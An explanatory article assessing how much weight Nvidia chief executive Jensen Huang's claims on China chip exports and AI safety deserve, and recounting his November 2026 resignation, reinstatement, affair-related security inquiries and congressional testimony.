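Kennedy is right that Huang's endorsement is worth little by itself, because almost any chief executive would say their own product is safe. Suppose a senator thinks a sale is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If Huang would call it safe 95 per cent of the time when it is, and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't, his saying so should raise the senator's estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50 to only 54 per cent.

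Senator Kennedy can check Huang's reasons without trusting him, for example by finding out whether Huawei has enough chips to supply China. By skipping the meeting, Kennedy also gave up the chance to question someone who knows far more than most people about what Chinese customers want to buy.

Huang's statements deserve more weight when they hurt his own case. On the day Kennedy stayed away, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, even though he was asking for permission to sell it there. His doubt proved justified. By contrast, he said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. That claim suited Nvidia, and he has since had to abandon it.

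On AI safety his interests are more mixed. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down, but it also supplies and partly owns OpenAI and Anthropic, which say they want to pace development. A disaster that made governments close those labs would hurt Nvidia badly. Based on its interests alone, Nvidia would probably favour fast growth and a lot of computing for safety tests, which is what Huang recommends. He may still be right, but his claim that speed and safety rarely conflict needs the most careful checking, because Nvidia profits from both.

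The labs' warnings need the same treatment. Amodei's proposals could help Anthropic keep its lead, but they could also cost it revenue. Huang readily suspects others of commercial motives. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said about cybersecurity at the Goldman Sachs conference in September, Scribner reported. By that standard, Nvidia's safety software would be suspect too. The software may still work well, and engineers can test it by attacking it.

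### The resignation and return of November 2026

On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The company said it had no reason to believe that national security or its own information had been compromised, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

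The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) noted that neither the press release nor the official filing gave a reason. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair. The shares fell by nearly 12 per cent in early trading.

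On 17 November Jones told investors that Nvidia had no intention of bringing Huang back, TheWrap reported. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to bring him back. It said it was satisfied with his candour and, after input from senior government officials, confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia board reinstates Huang as president and CEO as probe continues*. Huang denied that the president had put pressure on the directors. But Huang told the House that Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board to urge them to take him back, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Whether that counts as pressure depends partly on what Vance said, which isn't public.

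The shares closed 31.5 per cent higher on 23 November, then lost more than 9 per cent by 3 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). That would leave them about a fifth above their price just before his return.

Huang's personal conduct matters here because of his office and because of China. He admitted an affair with a senior Nvidia executive, who according to press reports worked directly under him, and another with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. Much about the second affair is still in dispute:

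| Question | Established or admitted | Alleged | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang | Jensen Huang says the affair began in late 2024 and ended around early 2026, and that he didn't tell the board | American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency | China denies it, and he says he never believed she was a spy |
| Nvidia's secrets | He left his phone and other devices in a room with her | Senators say he endangered national security | He says he gave her nothing sensitive and has no reason to think she took anything |
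| Megaspeed | Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025 | Prosecutors are investigating whether it smuggled chips to China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Favours from the government | Nvidia gave $25 million to the ballroom, and Trump pushed for Huang's return | Democrats suggest that gifts bought favourable decisions | Huang says Trump expected nothing in return for getting him reinstated |

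Leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Mast said Huang hadn't known that his security clearance required him to disclose relationships with foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*. Mast also said the answers they heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Dan Traficonte, an expert on competition with China at Northeastern University, told CBS News that he found Huang careful rather than disingenuous.

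At the public Senate hearing two days later, Huang went further than he had in the House. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* quotes him as saying that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but he blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia. On Tuesday he had said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed didn't divert chips, but on Thursday he said Nvidia was looking into whether Megaspeed had.

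The board's investigation was still open in early December. The Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about smuggling, though KIOS quotes an unnamed source saying investigators don't regard the company as a target. The Senate Banking Committee may also subpoena Nvidia's directors. No court or agency has found that Huang or Nvidia broke the law.

### Dependence on one executive

The analyst Dan Ives said in CBS News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Nvidia's board "had no choice" but to bring Huang back because his absence had become a problem for the world economy. If so, the directors can't really discipline him. Huang had run the company for 33 years without a chair above him, and until November Nvidia was one of only two S&P 500 companies without one, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board's Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* (2026).

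The share price reflects how much investors think Nvidia depends on Huang, and they may be overestimating it. Eleven days is too short to tell whether they are. The excellent results Kress presented on 17 November covered a quarter that ended while Huang was still in charge, and a chip that Nvidia sells this year reflects decisions made years ago. His loss would probably show first in deals with suppliers and governments, where people trust him personally.

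Critics were more worried about how the board reached its decision. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told The Korea Times that the directors had reached a verdict "before the evidence is in". She also pointed out that the government which grants Nvidia's export licences now vouches for its chief executive, and that a later administration could withdraw its support. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, said the board had proved it wasn't independent.

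Nvidia has added some checks. Jones remains chair, and a new board committee of independent directors oversees export controls. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer. On 23 November the company said the officer would report to a board committee, according to Business Today, but a week later WXXI News said the officer would report to Huang and the board. An officer who has to tell the chief executive that a sale is illegal would be much safer reporting to the committee.

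Huang's return is the most dramatic thing the government has done for him, and it had little to do with his opinions about AI. Trump acknowledged that the falling stock market helped prompt his support. Some of Huang's success over chip exports may have the same cause, because a president who watches share prices has reason to help the head of a company this large, whether or not he finds the argument about Huawei convincing.

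### Whether the scandal weakened his voice on China

Huang has clearly lost some credibility in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit". Pete Ricketts told him at the Senate hearing, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Huang also hurt his own authority when he told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". By then he had been advising Trump on chips and China for more than a year.

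Some of this hostility existed before. In December 2025, Ricketts sponsored a bill to block chip exports, and Kennedy refused to meet Huang the same week. This time, Republicans attacked Huang in public while Trump was defending him. During the hearing, Trump posted that Huang was the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry, though he later said Republicans should investigate as they saw fit.

Huang seems to have made some concessions. Moolenaar said Huang had stopped calling smuggling "fake news" and was softening his opposition to bills against it, Infokava reported. Nvidia now says it will require customers to run software that tracks its chips. But Huang still wants to sell to China, and his main argument, that a ban helps Huawei, is unchanged. The smuggling scandal has no bearing on whether that argument is right.

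Huang also still has Trump as an ally. Trump is his most important ally for individual sales because the Commerce Department, which issues the licences, answers to him. Congress can bypass the administration only by writing limits into law. Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, said she and her colleagues were trying to pass the chip provisions that Huang had helped to defeat a year earlier.
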